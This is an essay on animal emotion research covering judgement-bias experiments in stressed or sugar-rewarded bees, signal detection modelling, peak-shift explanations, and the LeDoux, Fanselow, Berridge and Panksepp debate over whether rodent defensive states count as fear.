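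The fluoxetine experiment has a worse problem, because either outcome could have passed as evidence of a shared system. Treated crabs hid less, as one might expect of an antidepressant that also relieves anxiety in people, and Hamilton and colleagues consider this consistent with serotonin's role in vertebrates. But fluoxetine increases the amount of serotonin available between neurons, and injected serotonin makes crayfish avoid light, so more hiding would have agreed with the crayfish results. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the extra serotonin may have caused neurons to release less of it. Bacqué-Cazenave, Bharatiya and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior*, add that serotonin drugs act differently on invertebrate and vertebrate receptors, and that serotonin influences movement, sleep and feeding as well as anxiety.

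A functional definition does not require shared chemistry, so chlordiazepoxide's lack of effect on the building controller does not rule it out. The drug is more useful for finding out which effects belong to the same state. In shocked crayfish, it removed the avoidance of light but left serotonin and blood glucose high. If the state is whatever causes both the avoidance and the high glucose, a crayfish on the drug is still in that state while it explores the lit arms. If the state is what the drug removes, its only demonstrated effect is on how the crayfish behaves in the maze, and most of the evidence for fan-out, in which one state has many effects, is gone. To defend the second definition, an experimenter would have to find other effects of the shocks, perhaps on feeding or fighting, that the drug also removes.

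## Shaken honeybees and rewarded bumblebees

Nobody has tested whether a shocked crayfish responds differently to an ambiguous cue, but several teams have run that test on bees. Their experiments bear mainly on global modulation, the requirement that one state change several processes at once. The heater's accumulated error changes only its power, whereas a bee that has just survived an attack might interpret smells differently, take longer to return to foraging and have different chemicals in its blood.

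### How to test an animal's judgement

Anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous information as threatening. Researchers look for a similar tendency in animals by measuring judgement bias, a shift towards treating an ambiguous cue as a sign of something good or bad. The test has four steps.

1. The experimenter trains animals to tell two cues apart. One, such as a blue card, predicts a reward. The other, such as a green card, predicts a punishment, a smaller reward or nothing.
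2. Some of the animals then have a good or bad experience that has nothing to do with the cues, while the rest serve as controls.
3. The experimenter presents cues that lie between the two, such as blue-green cards, without any reward or punishment.
4. If the animals that had a bad experience treat the intermediate cues more like the bad cue than the controls do, researchers call them "pessimistic". If the animals that had a good experience treat them more like the good cue, researchers call them "optimistic".

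These labels describe choices and don't imply gloomy or cheerful thoughts. Mendl reports in *Shared feelings?* (2026) that researchers developed the test for rats and have since used it in more than 200 studies of mammals, birds, fish, cephalopods and insects. He suggests that the bias works like a Bayesian prior, an expectation that an animal brings to new evidence. An animal that has recently had bad luck is probably in a bad environment, so caution makes sense when the evidence is unclear.

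### A minute on the shaker

*Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) was the first study to give the test to an invertebrate. Each honeybee sat in a small harness. A harnessed bee extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it drinks with, when it smells something it associates with sugar. The team paired a 1:9 mixture of two odours, hexanol and octanone, with sugar, and a 9:1 mixture with bitter quinine or, for some bees, a weaker sugar solution. After presenting each mixture six times, the team shook half of the bees on a laboratory shaker for 60 seconds to imitate an animal such as a honey badger breaking into the nest. Within five minutes, they began presenting both mixtures and three intermediate ones (3:7, 1:1 and 7:3) in random order, with no food.

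The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 controls to extend the proboscis to the 9:1 mixture and to the mixture most like it, 7:3. They responded to the sugar mixture about as often as the controls did, so shaking had probably not put them off food or damaged their sense of smell. In other bees, the team measured signalling chemicals in the haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood. About five minutes after shaking, dopamine was on average 49 per cent lower than in unshaken bees, octopamine 28 per cent lower and serotonin 67 per cent lower. Serotonin rose in stressed crayfish, but it was measured in the brain.

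Bateson and colleagues conclude that the bees were in a negative emotional state but make no claim about feelings. They add that it would be inconsistent to accept this bias as confirmation of anxiety in dogs or rats and reject it in honeybees. They are right, but one could also resolve the inconsistency by trusting the test less in dogs and rats.

A difficulty is that shaking had its largest effect on the 9:1 mixture, which was not supposed to be ambiguous because the bees had met it in training. The team replies that the task was hard and that some bees still responded to this mixture as if it meant sugar. But shaking could also have made the bees better at telling the odours apart. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* that arousal and chemicals such as octopamine might have this effect, although the shaken bees had less octopamine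 in their haemolymph.

### A changed criterion or a sharper nose

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. Suppose each cue has a position C from 1 (the rewarded cue) to 5 (the punished cue), and the animal perceives this position with some random error, or noise, of typical size σ. The animal responds as if to the rewarded cue whenever the perceived position is below a boundary B, which is its criterion. For one common shape of noise, the probability of this response is

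P = 1/(1 + exp(−(B − C)/σ))

A pessimistic animal has a lower criterion, so a cue must look more like the rewarded one before the animal responds. A more sensitive animal has less noise. The table starts from B = 3 and σ = 1 and changes one number at a time.

| Cue | At first | Lower criterion (B = 2) | Better sensitivity (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rewarded) | 88% | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 88% |
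| 3 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 (punished) | 12% | 5% | 2% |

At cue 4, responses fall from 27 to 12 per cent in both cases, so an experimenter who tested only that cue could not distinguish pessimism from a better sense of smell. At cue 2, the lower criterion reduces responses, while the better sensitivity increases them.

The honeybees' results don't exactly match either column. Shaken bees responded less at the punished end and about the same at the rewarded end, which made the curve steeper, as better sensitivity would. But better sensitivity alone should also have increased responses to the sugar mixture, unless nearly all the bees were already responding to it. Shaking may have changed both numbers.

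### A choice between two chambers

The honeybee test is a "go/no-go" test, in which the animal either responds or does nothing. A bee that does nothing may be pessimistic, but it may also be inattentive or not hungry. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) therefore used an active-choice test, in which a bumblebee shows its judgement by entering one of two chambers. For some bees, a blue screen meant that the left chamber contained 50 per cent sugar solution, and a green screen meant that the right chamber contained 30 per cent. The other chamber always contained water. The colours and sides varied between bees.

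Before each test, 16 bees spent a minute on a shaker, 16 spent three seconds pressed under a motor-driven sponge, and 16 flew in undisturbed. Each bee saw the two trained colours and three intermediate ones, one at a time, with only water in the chambers. Every bee made a choice every time, but the stressed bees were less likely to choose the chamber that had held the stronger sugar solution. Shaking reduced the odds of that choice by about 77 per cent and squeezing by about 72 per cent.

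Procenko and colleagues then fitted the equation above. They found no sign that stress had changed sensitivity, and σ was 0.56 for all three groups. The criterion was 3.38 in the control bees, 2.55 in the shaken bees and 2.68 in the squeezed bees. With these values, a typical control bee shown the middle colour chooses the high-reward chamber 66 per cent of the time, a shaken bee 31 per cent and a squeezed bee 36 per cent. Inattention is an unlikely explanation because it would have increased the noise. Loss of appetite is also unlikely, because in a separate experiment stressed and unstressed bees drank sugar solution at similar rates.

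The squeezed bees made pessimistic choices, but they also chose faster than the controls. Some earlier work took speed as the sign of optimism, and by that measure these bees would have been classified as optimists.

This is the best evidence so far that a bad experience lowers a bee's criterion, although the experimenter knew which treatment each bee had received. It is less clear what the new criterion represents. The control bees behaved as if the stronger sugar mattered 3.6 times as much as the weaker one, whereas the shaken bees behaved as if the weaker one mattered 4.6 times as much. Procenko and colleagues doubt that stress made bees prefer weaker sugar, so they conclude that the shaken bees expected the stronger sugar less often. If the stronger sugar's relative value had not changed, these bees acted as if it were available on 6 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent in training.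 If they valued both strengths equally, the figure is 18 per cent. The team finds the direction of the change easier to explain than its size, and suggests that the bees may have perceived the intermediate colours less precisely than the model assumes.

They also fitted a drift diffusion model, in which an animal adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, each of which triggers a different choice. This model is also an integrator, but it works within a single decision. For the middle colour, the evidence drifted slightly towards the high-reward choice in control bees and slightly towards the low-reward choice in stressed ones. The model fitted the bees' choices well, but not how long they took to choose.

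Baciadonna and colleagues also describe a similar experiment on fruit flies by Deakin and others. Flies in a T-shaped maze learned that one odour meant sugar and another meant a mild electric shock. Shaken flies were less likely than other flies to approach a 1:1 mixture of the two. However, the flies were tested in groups, so they may have influenced one another, and the mixture may not have smelled halfway between the two odours.

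### A drop of sugar before the test

Good experiences appear to have the opposite effect. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes a bumblebee experiment published in 2016 by Chittka's laboratory in London. Twenty-four bees learned that a cylinder under, say, a blue card on the left contained 30 per cent sugar solution and one under a green card on the right contained only water. Just before the test, half of the bees found a 5-microlitre drop of 60 per cent sugar solution in the tunnel to the arena. These bees were quicker than the others to enter a cylinder under a blue-green card in the middle. With cards closer to either trained colour, the difference was not statistically significant.

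The London team then gave other bees the same drop and squeezed them with a sponge for three seconds to mimic capture by a crab spider on a flower. Bees that had drunk the sugar went back to foraging sooner than bees that had not. Fluphenazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, removed both benefits of the sugar but did not slow the recovery of bees that had received no sugar. This is what one would expect if a central state caused both benefits.

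The main rival explanation is appetite. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, argue that a taste of strong sugar makes bees keener to forage, and so more willing to accept doubtful flowers. The sugar also raised the temperature of the thorax, which is associated with motivation to forage. The London team had found that the sugar did not make bees fly faster, but Baracchi and colleagues object that the arena was only 61 centimetres long. A bee flying at the average speed they give, 4 to 5 metres per second, would cross it in about 0.15 seconds, so small differences would be hard to detect. A better control tested colours outside the trained range, which the sugar did not make bees any quicker to explore.

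Baracchi and colleagues also find the role of dopamine puzzling, since other research on bees had identified octopamine as the signal for sugar rewards. The London team had tried to block octopamine too, with no effect, but the drug it chose acts mainly on serotonin receptors. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that octopamine is not involved.

Plowright, in *Bumblebees at work in an emotion-like state*, points out that the team called the sugar "unexpected" without varying what the bees expected. Another group of bees could receive the same drop before every foraging trip. If the drop merely stimulates appetite, it should still affect the bees once they expect it, but if its effect depends on pleasant surprise, the effect should fade.

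Chittka and colleagues respond to the appetite explanation by arguing that motivation is itself a mental state, so the critics have only replaced one emotion-related explanation with another. This does not help much in setting a threshold, because hunger is also a motivational state and hardly anyone counts it as an emotion. If a taste of sugar only makes a bee want more sugar, the taste has changed one process.

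Later experiments address the criticism better. According to Mendl's commentary, Romero-González and colleagues (2025) repeated the sugar treatment with an active-choice test in a T-shaped maze. When the maze was an ambiguous colour, bees given sugar were more likely than controls to choose the high-reward arm (48 bees per group). Extra energy would make bees faster but would not explain why they chose that arm more often.

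The same researchers asked whether one bee could pass its state to another. With 24 bees per treatment, they measured how soon each bee visited a flower of an ambiguous colour. Bees that had spent 30 seconds with a bee that had just drunk sugar were as quick as bees that had drunk it themselves, and quicker than bees that had met an unfed one. The effect disappeared in the dark, so smell or taste alone could not have caused it. It remained when a long transparent partition separated the bees, but not when the partition was short. Romero-González and colleagues suggest that the long partition kept the bees close enough to see each other properly, and Mendl proposes checking this by measuring how long they spent near each other.

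If this is right, seeing a contented neighbour is a second cause of the same bias. But the contagion tests relied on speed, which was misleading in the squeezed bees, so the neighbour may only have excited the bee that saw it. Repeating the contagion tests in the T-shaped maze would help to settle this.

### Has the learned curve moved?

*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) offers an explanation from the psychology of learning. An animal that has learned to respond to one colour and ignore another often responds at least as much to a third colour as to the rewarded one, if the third colour lies beyond the rewarded one on the side away from the unrewarded one. This is called peak shift. A common explanation is that training produces two overlapping curves, one that promotes responses around the rewarded colour and one that inhibits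 them around the unrewarded colour.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that bees find sugar at colour C and water at colour F in a series from A to F. The first curve is 9 at B, 10 at C and 9 at D, and the inhibiting curve subtracts 1, 3 and 5. The results are 8, 7 and 4, so the peak moves from C to B. If a drop of sugar then narrows the inhibiting curve so that it subtracts 0, 1 and 3, the results are 9, 9 and 6. D's share of all responses to these three colours rises from 21 to 25 per cent, while B's falls from 42 to 38 per cent. Because D lies between the trained colours, its larger share makes the bees look more optimistic.

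Strang and Muth found this pattern in bumblebees. They gave each bee an array of 24 artificial flowers in six colours and counted its first 20 visits. Bees that had just received sugar made on average 1.6 more visits to D than controls did and 1.5 fewer to B. This counts against the appetite explanation, because a greater appetite should have made bees less choosy about colours on both sides of C. However, the two differences are not independent, because only 20 visits were counted per bee and more visits to D meant fewer to other colours. The difference at B also narrowly missed statistical significance.

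In two further experiments, each with 32 bees, Strang and Muth changed the training to remove the peak shift, and the sugar no longer made a difference. In one experiment, the bees trained only with the rewarded colour. But a cue can't be ambiguous without a second colour that means no reward, so someone who explains the sugar's effect as optimism would also expect no difference here. In the other experiment, the trained colours were closer together, and the bees visited the rewarded colour more than any other. Only one of the six colours then lay between the trained ones, so there were fewer ambiguous flowers on which a bias could show.

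Even if peak shift explains the bias, it does not rule out an emotion, because an emotional state could be reshaping the curve. Strang and Muth suggest that affective states may work this way. But their explanation requires fewer changes, since altering one learned curve is enough.

### Optimists with less time to live

The direction of the bias may not show whether the bee's condition is good or bad. Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025), in *Age and attitude*, shortened honeybees' lives by puncturing the thorax with a needle or by anaesthetizing them with carbon dioxide for half an hour. The next day, they trained the bees on two odour mixtures and tested about 130 in each group. The injured and anaesthetized bees were more likely than controls to extend the proboscis to all three intermediate mixtures, as were bees infected with a gut parasite in a second experiment. "Rebel workers", which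 grow up while the colony has no queen and tend to live longer, were less likely than ordinary workers to respond to the intermediate mixtures. Responses to the trained mixtures did not differ significantly in any of the experiments.

Bees became more optimistic after being pierced in the thorax with a needle, even though the injury is harmful. Kuszewska and colleagues explain that a bee that will die soon has little to lose by trying a doubtful flower, and the colony benefits if such bees do the dangerous work. They argue that their results do not contradict those from the shaken honeybees, because their own bees had at least a day to recover, whereas the shaken bees took the test within minutes. They also concede that their go/no-go test may mainly have measured motivation.

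Hunger can also reverse the expected result. Strang and Muth cite sheep that behaved more optimistically after long-term food restriction and dogs that behaved more pessimistically after a meal. A bias in judgement can therefore reflect recent danger, hunger or a short remaining lifespan, and an experimenter needs other evidence to tell which.

### How many processes make a state global?

Together, the experiments report quite a few effects.

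| Experience | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking, in honeybees | Response to odours near the punished one; dopamine, octopamine and serotonin | Response to the rewarded odour |
| Shaking or squeezing, in bumblebees | Choice at ambiguous colours; speed of choice after squeezing | Drinking rate; apparently, sensitivity to colour |
| A drop of sugar, in bumblebees | Speed and choice at ambiguous colours; recovery from an attack; body temperature | Measured flight speed; exploration of unrelated colours |

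The list is less impressive if the effects depend on one another. A bee that expects more sugar will approach a doubtful flower sooner, choose the high-reward arm and return to foraging sooner after an attack, so a single change in expected reward would explain all three. The experience may change that expectation through the chemicals, and the warmer thorax may only prepare the bee for the flight. Two effects should count separately only if neither causes the other and an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Experimenters have met the second condition in fruit flies, where they removed the avoidance that followed air puffs but not the extra walking. Nobody has separated the bees' effects in this way.

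One bias in choice is therefore not enough for global modulation, even if it generalizes widely. The bias may affect any decision about an uncertain reward, and it clearly applies to cues that the bee learned in the laboratory. The crayfish experiments did not show an effect on learned cues.

Requiring changes in different kinds of process makes sense because a lasting change in behaviour can occur in a small part of an animal, without involving the brain. After repeated shocks that they cannot escape, many animals stop trying to escape even when they can, a condition known as learned helplessness. Chittka and colleagues report that researchers have produced it in decapitated cockroaches. To survive a predator, an animal needs to change more than one part of its behaviour, and a state that coordinates those changes can do what a local adjustment cannot.

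Changing a single gain, a number that multiplies a signal, would be enough to reproduce the judgement bias. In the model that Procenko and colleagues fitted, the control bees gave the stronger sugar 3.6 times the weight of the weaker one. Multiplying that weight by 0.06 reduces it to about 0.22, or 1/4.6, and moves the criterion from 3.38 to 2.55, the same shift that shaking produced. A programmer could write a controller that learns which colour goes with which chamber, and add one line that sets the gain to 0.06 for ten minutes after a collision. That controller would pass the active-choice test as convincingly as a bumblebee. The heater's Kp is also a gain, and the heater with a monitoring loop already adjusts it according to how things are going.

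A central state is supposed to be one thing with many effects, so the controller's state can be a single number. Whether the modulation is global depends on how many processes use that number. If the controller also used it to set how fast it learned, which sensors it checked and how much battery power it kept in reserve, the modulation would be global by any reasonable standard. There is no obvious place to draw a line between one process and four, and a theorist who drew it at three would have to explain why two were too few. It would be easier to defend global modulation as a matter of degree, in which case the bees in these experiments have shown only a little of it.

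Honeybees that meet hornets may show more. According to Baciadonna and colleagues, these bees retreat to the nest, perform fewer of the dances that send nestmates to food, and make vibrating signals that stop other bees from dancing. The signals are associated with lower dopamine even in nestmates that never met the hornet. Feeding bees dopamine reversed these effects, and a substance that the body turns into dopamine made bees less averse to the predator and restored their sense of smell and their learning. Communication, avoidance, smell and learning are different enough to count as separate processes. However, dopamine affects many processes in a bee's brain, so extra dopamine could restore all four at once even if the hornet had disturbed each one separately.

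## Threatened rats and people: survival circuits or emotions

It is easier to doubt that flies, crayfish and bees have emotions than that rats do, because the states researchers have found in the invertebrates seem to change so little. In a standard experiment, a rat hears a neutral tone and receives an electric shock to the feet. Once the rat has learned the connection, the tone alone makes it freeze.

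A rat that has repeatedly heard a tone just before a shock will freeze when it hears the tone alone. Most researchers call this learning fear conditioning. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, prefers "Pavlovian defense conditioning", because he thinks the experiment shows how a brain detects and responds to a threat, not whether the rat is afraid. If fear has to be conscious, as he later argued, then the effects of the rat's state on its behaviour, however many there are, are not enough to make that state an emotion.

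### What the tone changes

Signals from the tone reach the lateral part of the amygdala, then its central part, and then the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the brain that controls freezing. Damage to one part of this region disrupts freezing. Freezing is innate, and learning only gives it a new trigger.

The tone also suppresses eating and makes a hungry rat press a bar for food less often. By itself this is weak evidence of a broader state, since a rat that freezes can't press a bar, just as a running fly can't eat. But the same tone strengthens actions the rat has learned in order to avoid something unpleasant, and rats will learn a new action if it switches the tone off, even though freezing would hinder both.

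The central amygdala also activates neurons that release noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine. These chemicals enhance sensory processing and memory, and they make the defence circuit more responsive to the threat, which helps keep the circuit active. Stress hormones act more slowly and can prolong the state.

The rat's state therefore fits the criteria of persistence and global modulation well. The rat experiments also show two things that the crayfish experiments did not settle. A learned signal can trigger the state, and the state affects actions the animal did not evolve to perform, such as pressing a bar. By Anderson and Adolphs's criteria, the state is a strong candidate for an emotion.

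### LeDoux's survival circuits

LeDoux accepts these findings but describes them differently. He defines a survival circuit as a neural system that detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and controls the responses to it. His minimum list covers defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. The list can include temperature control, the animal equivalent of a thermostat, without implying that a thermostat has emotions, because LeDoux does not claim that survival circuits are emotions.

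LeDoux says an active survival circuit can put the animal into a global organismic state. The brain directs its resources to the problem at hand, so attention, memory and learned actions all favour solving it, and the body's responses feed back to the brain and add to its arousal. This is close to Anderson and Adolphs's central state. LeDoux thinks invertebrates may have such states too.

LeDoux had two reasons for avoiding emotion words. First, his survival circuits don't match the usual lists of basic emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust, which people supposedly inherited from other animals. For example, his scheme has no circuit for anger. An animal may attack to protect itself, compete for a mate or catch prey, and he assigns these attacks to the circuits for defence, reproduction and feeding. Second, theorists posit basic emotion circuits to explain feelings, whereas survival circuits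 exist to control behaviour and influence feelings only indirectly.

In 2012 he said that he was not trying to define emotion. He proposed that a feeling of fear occurs when consciousness detects an active survival circuit or the resulting global state, and then appraises and labels it. He left open whether other mammals, or even invertebrates, can do this.

### Fear as a conscious state

LeDoux's later work uses emotion words more strictly. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, LeDoux and Pine (2016) propose that scientists use "fear" and "anxiety" only for feelings. They distinguish two brain systems. One, mostly below the cortex and including the amygdala, controls defensive behaviour and bodily changes, largely without consciousness. The other, mostly in the cortex, generates the feelings. The first can still affect the second, for instance by arousing the brain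 and body.

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as "the conscious feeling one has when in danger". Their account of that feeling draws on a philosophical dispute about consciousness. According to first-order theories, processing a stimulus in the right way is enough to experience it. A person consciously sees a red apple, for example, if their visual cortex represents the apple in that way. According to higher-order theories, the person must also represent that first representation, which requires areas of the cortex that support attention and working memory. LeDoux and Brown add that an emotional experience must involve the self. On their view, fear comes from interpreting a situation as one that may harm you.

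This account has the advantage of covering fears with no obvious survival circuit behind them. LeDoux and Pine point out that people can fear death in the abstract or worry that their lives have no meaning. LeDoux goes further in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, arguing that fear, unlike danger, is not universal, because a person's memories and culture shape the experience.

### Threats that people don't see

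The evidence for separate systems comes mainly from cases in which people's reactions don't match their feelings. In masking experiments, researchers flash a threatening picture very briefly and follow it immediately with another image, so that people say they didn't see the threatening one. The picture still activates the amygdala and produces bodily responses. According to LeDoux and Brown, people report no fear, even when researchers ask them to examine their experience carefully.

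Blindsight produces a similar result. After damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, some patients cannot consciously see anything in the opposite half of their visual field. Threatening images shown there still activate the amygdala and cause bodily responses, but the patients deny seeing them and report no fear.

Amygdala damage has roughly the reverse effect. It disrupts bodily reactions to threats, yet patients can still feel fear, panic and pain. LeDoux and Pine acknowledge earlier reports of weaker feelings after amygdala damage and attribute them to the loss of the amygdala's indirect influence. This explanation is plausible, but it means their view fits both intact and reduced feelings.

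Neither kind of case would be conclusive on its own. Reactions to unseen threats could occur because a weak state can change the heart rate but only a strong one produces a feeling, just as a single draining store in a fly could affect walking for longer than vision. The amygdala patients count against this explanation, because they have the feeling without the usual reactions. But they show only that the feeling does not require the amygdala, and a central state of fear could involve much more of the brain.

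LeDoux and his co-authors also cite the weak correlation between people's reports of fear and their behaviour or bodily responses. They argue that if one circuit controlled all of these, the correlation should be strong. This doesn't follow. Suppose that one state S causes both a bodily response B and a reported feeling F, and that B and F have nothing else in common. In a simple linear model,

r(B, F) = r(B, S) × r(F, S)

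where r is the correlation between two quantities. If the response and the report each have a correlation of 0.5 with the state, their correlation with each other is only 0.25. Heart rate also depends on fitness and posture, and people use rating scales differently, so a weak correlation is to be expected even if there is a single underlying state.

*Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* reports that, in a brain imaging study, fear ratings and bodily responses were positively related. The amygdala, the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex best predicted the bodily responses, but other frontal areas best predicted the ratings. The study leaves open whether the rating is a later product of the bodily reaction, in which case the two would be stages of one process.

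The experiment with air puffs to the eye also suggests a closer connection than one might expect from LeDoux's view, since ketamine reduced both the lasting eye closure and the unpleasantness. A lasting reaction may therefore be a better guide to feeling than a reflex.

### Drugs that calm rodents

LeDoux and Pine begin with a failure in the search for anxiety drugs. Researchers often test a possible anxiety drug by putting rodents somewhere threatening, such as a brightly lit open space. If the drug makes them spend more time there, it becomes a candidate for treating people. LeDoux and Pine say this method has produced some new medicines, but that these medicines relieve anxious feelings inconsistently.

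LeDoux and Pine's main example is a group of drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which is involved in the response to stress. In more than 20 years of animal experiments, interfering with these receptors fairly consistently reduced defensive behaviour and the accompanying bodily changes. The drugs reach the same receptors in people but have helped patients little. LeDoux and Pine consider this consistent with separate systems for defensive behaviour and feelings, since a drug that acts on one need not change the other.

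On the two-system view, the drugs should make anxious patients less defensive, perhaps less inclined to avoid things, while leaving them just as anxious. If the drugs change neither behaviour nor feelings in people, the problem lies in the step from rodents to humans, and the distinction between the two systems doesn't explain it. LeDoux and Pine say it is not yet known how much different medicines affect each system. A trial that measured both behaviour and feelings in the same patients would be more informative than another that measured only whether they felt better.

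Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, offers another explanation, that freezing at a tone may be a poor test for anxiety drugs and other animal tests may work better. He also cites the argument that many existing anxiety drugs came from research on fearful reactions in animals. LeDoux and Pine reply that drugs such as benzodiazepines may help by blunting emotion in general or by impairing attention and memory. That may be true, but it should be tested before anyone discounts a successful drug. Their reply would not apply to a drug that reduced anxiety without dulling pleasure or memory.

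### Should scientists trust what people report?

Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear*, take LeDoux and Pine to mean that defensive responses are unrelated to the experience of fear. *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*, a letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry, argues that clinicians could then learn nothing about what patients feel from their behaviour and physiology, yet such measures have helped predict which treatments work. It adds that psychology had good reasons for moving away from self-reports, which can be unreliable and biased, are only roughly quantitative, and exclude anyone who can't use language.

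This is a strong objection to the view that defence and feeling are unrelated, but LeDoux and Pine claim only that the two correlate poorly and that defensive circuits contribute indirectly to feelings. A measure that correlates weakly with a feeling can still be useful, especially alongside others.

Fanselow treats fear as a brain state that comes between a threat and the animal's defence. He and his colleagues have argued that science should replace inaccurate subjective explanations with better-grounded ones. LeDoux and Pine object that this would exclude human experience from study, even though bad feelings are usually why patients come to a clinic. Researchers on either side can still use the other's measurements. A clinician, for example, can ask how a patient feels and also record what the patient avoids.

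### Basic emotions under another name

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino argues that survival circuits are basic emotions under another name. LeDoux's own contrast between them partly supports this. One of the two differences he draws disappears if a theorist stops claiming that a basic emotion has to produce a feeling. A basic emotion of fear would still be an inherited system that detects danger and organizes the body to meet it, which is much of what people wanted it to be.

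The other difference is harder to remove, because basic emotion theories do not normally include thirst or temperature regulation and usually treat anger as a single emotion. Someone who accepts Scarantino's point about defence must therefore either count thirst as an emotion or explain why it is not one. The relabelling works best for fear, and LeDoux's framework may still divide aggression more accurately.

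### Emotion without reflection

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotional behaviour in mammals, thought that feelings arise below the cortex. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, he drew on experiments in which electrical stimulation of regions there produced organized emotional behaviour. He listed seven basic emotions, including FEAR, RAGE and PLAY, and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the ordinary English words. On his view, the frightened rat feels something without having to reflect on its own state. LeDoux and Brown describe this as a first-order theory of emotion. Findings from amygdala damage could refute this theory only if the amygdala produces the feeling.

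Berridge argues instead that an emotion can occur with or without a feeling. He describes an experiment in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. But thirsty people poured more of a fruit drink, drank more and were willing to pay more for it after happy faces than after neutral ones. All three measures fell after angry faces. Arousal alone would not explain effects in opposite directions. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty. Berridge also acknowledges that glimpsing an angry face is not the same as being angry.

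In both this experiment and LeDoux's masking studies, an unseen stimulus changes what a person does without changing what the person reports. LeDoux infers that the reaction isn't fear, because fear is a feeling, while Berridge infers that an emotional process can occur without being felt. The data alone don't show which description is right.

Berridge has better evidence that animal behaviour can reveal something about human feelings. When his group removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats stopped wanting to eat but still made the facial movements that sweet tastes normally produce. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more without increasing those movements. Both results went against his expectation that dopamine produces pleasure. Around 2000, human studies began to show the same separation between wanting and liking. For example, drugs that block dopamine receptors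 reduced people's ratings of how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but not of how much they liked it.

The rats' behaviour therefore predicted what people later reported. This counts against any general claim that we can't learn about feelings from animal behaviour, but the evidence concerns reward rather than fear and doesn't prove that the rats enjoyed the sugar.

### One rat, five descriptions

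Anderson and Adolphs reserve the word "emotion" for the central state, which in people causes the feeling as well as the other effects. LeDoux and Pine reply that any version of this view in which one state contributes to both feelings and bodily responses is a fear-circuit view, so the same evidence counts against it. Their objection is fair if the state is activity in the amygdala, but less fair if the state is defined by what it does, without specifying where it is in the brain.

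The table shows how the main participants describe a rat that freezes at a tone.

| Theorist | The rat's state | Does the rat feel it? |
|---|---|---|
| LeDoux | A global organismic state, which is not fear | Unknown |
| Fanselow | Fear, a brain state between threat and defence | Not part of the explanation |
| Anderson and Adolphs | Fear, a central emotion state | Left open |
| Berridge | "Fear" in quotation marks, a core emotional process | Possibly |
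| Panksepp | FEAR, a basic emotion | Yes |

All five agree that the rat has an internal state that organizes its defence. Whether to call that state fear is a question about how to use the word, and it would remain even if everyone knew what the rat's brain was doing and what, if anything, the rat felt.

Word choice can still have practical consequences. LeDoux worries that the name "fear circuit" leads researchers to look for human treatments in the wrong place. But according to The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), researchers who avoid the word "mood" in animals have to write about a "temporally extended affective state", which few people outside the field would recognize as something that matters to them. The article also points out that researchers readily credit a monkey with memory if it looks longer at a new picture than at one it has seen before,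 without asking whether the monkey consciously remembers anything.

Thirteen experts replied to the article, and they did not agree. One would separate being in a state of fear from feeling afraid and from having the concept of fear, so that scientists could study the state in animals and robots. Another would stop using "emotion" as a scientific term because it is too broad. A third believes that two traditions in the field use the same words in different senses, and that evidence cannot settle even their most basic disagreements.

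Researchers can answer some of these questions, such as whether one process in the human brain causes both lasting defensive reactions and feelings of fear, and whether a drug can change one without the other. Whether rats feel afraid is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to test.

*Why emotion research is stuck*, a later essay by a neuroscientist in The Transmitter, proposes studying something between simple conditioning and consciousness. A rat might first learn that a tone and a light go together, and then that the light comes with a shock. If the rat then acts threatened when it hears the tone alone, it has inferred the danger, because the tone never came with a shock. The essay reports that rodents can do this and that part of the prefrontal cortex links the direct and indirect signs of danger. Requiring such an inference would be a stricter threshold than conditioning, and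 it would not depend on whether the rat is aware of anything. But a fairly simple program could meet it by storing which events go together and following the links.

### Awareness as a threshold

Requiring awareness for emotion excludes thermostats, but LeDoux's reason for requiring it is his concern with people who seek help because they feel bad. Anyone who cares about suffering has reason to distinguish systems that feel from systems that don't. LeDoux told The Transmitter that he first studied emotion in split-brain patients in the 1970s and turned to rats because the methods for studying the human brain were so limited.

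That is a good reason to study feelings, but it doesn't show that an unfelt state cannot be an emotion. Awareness alone also can't define emotion, because hunger and pain are conscious too. LeDoux and Pine distinguish emotional experiences from others by the inputs to the cortex. For fear, these include signs of danger and of the body's response to it, so they too rely on what causes the state.

The rat meets the awareness threshold if Panksepp's account of consciousness is correct. It may not if conscious fear needs the parts of the prefrontal cortex that LeDoux emphasizes, since he reports that most other mammals lack one of the key areas. He also allows that animals might have cruder good or bad feelings, without the finer distinctions that language makes possible.

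A higher-order theory could also count a machine as having emotions. The heater with a monitoring loop measures how well its own control is working, so it represents an internal state as well as the room's temperature. LeDoux and Brown would exclude it because it has no working memory, no attention and nothing like a self, but these are further functional conditions that an engineer could try to meet. A related difficulty, raised in a review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, is that it is unclear why consciousness should count as separate from the rest of cognition if it only represents mental contents again.

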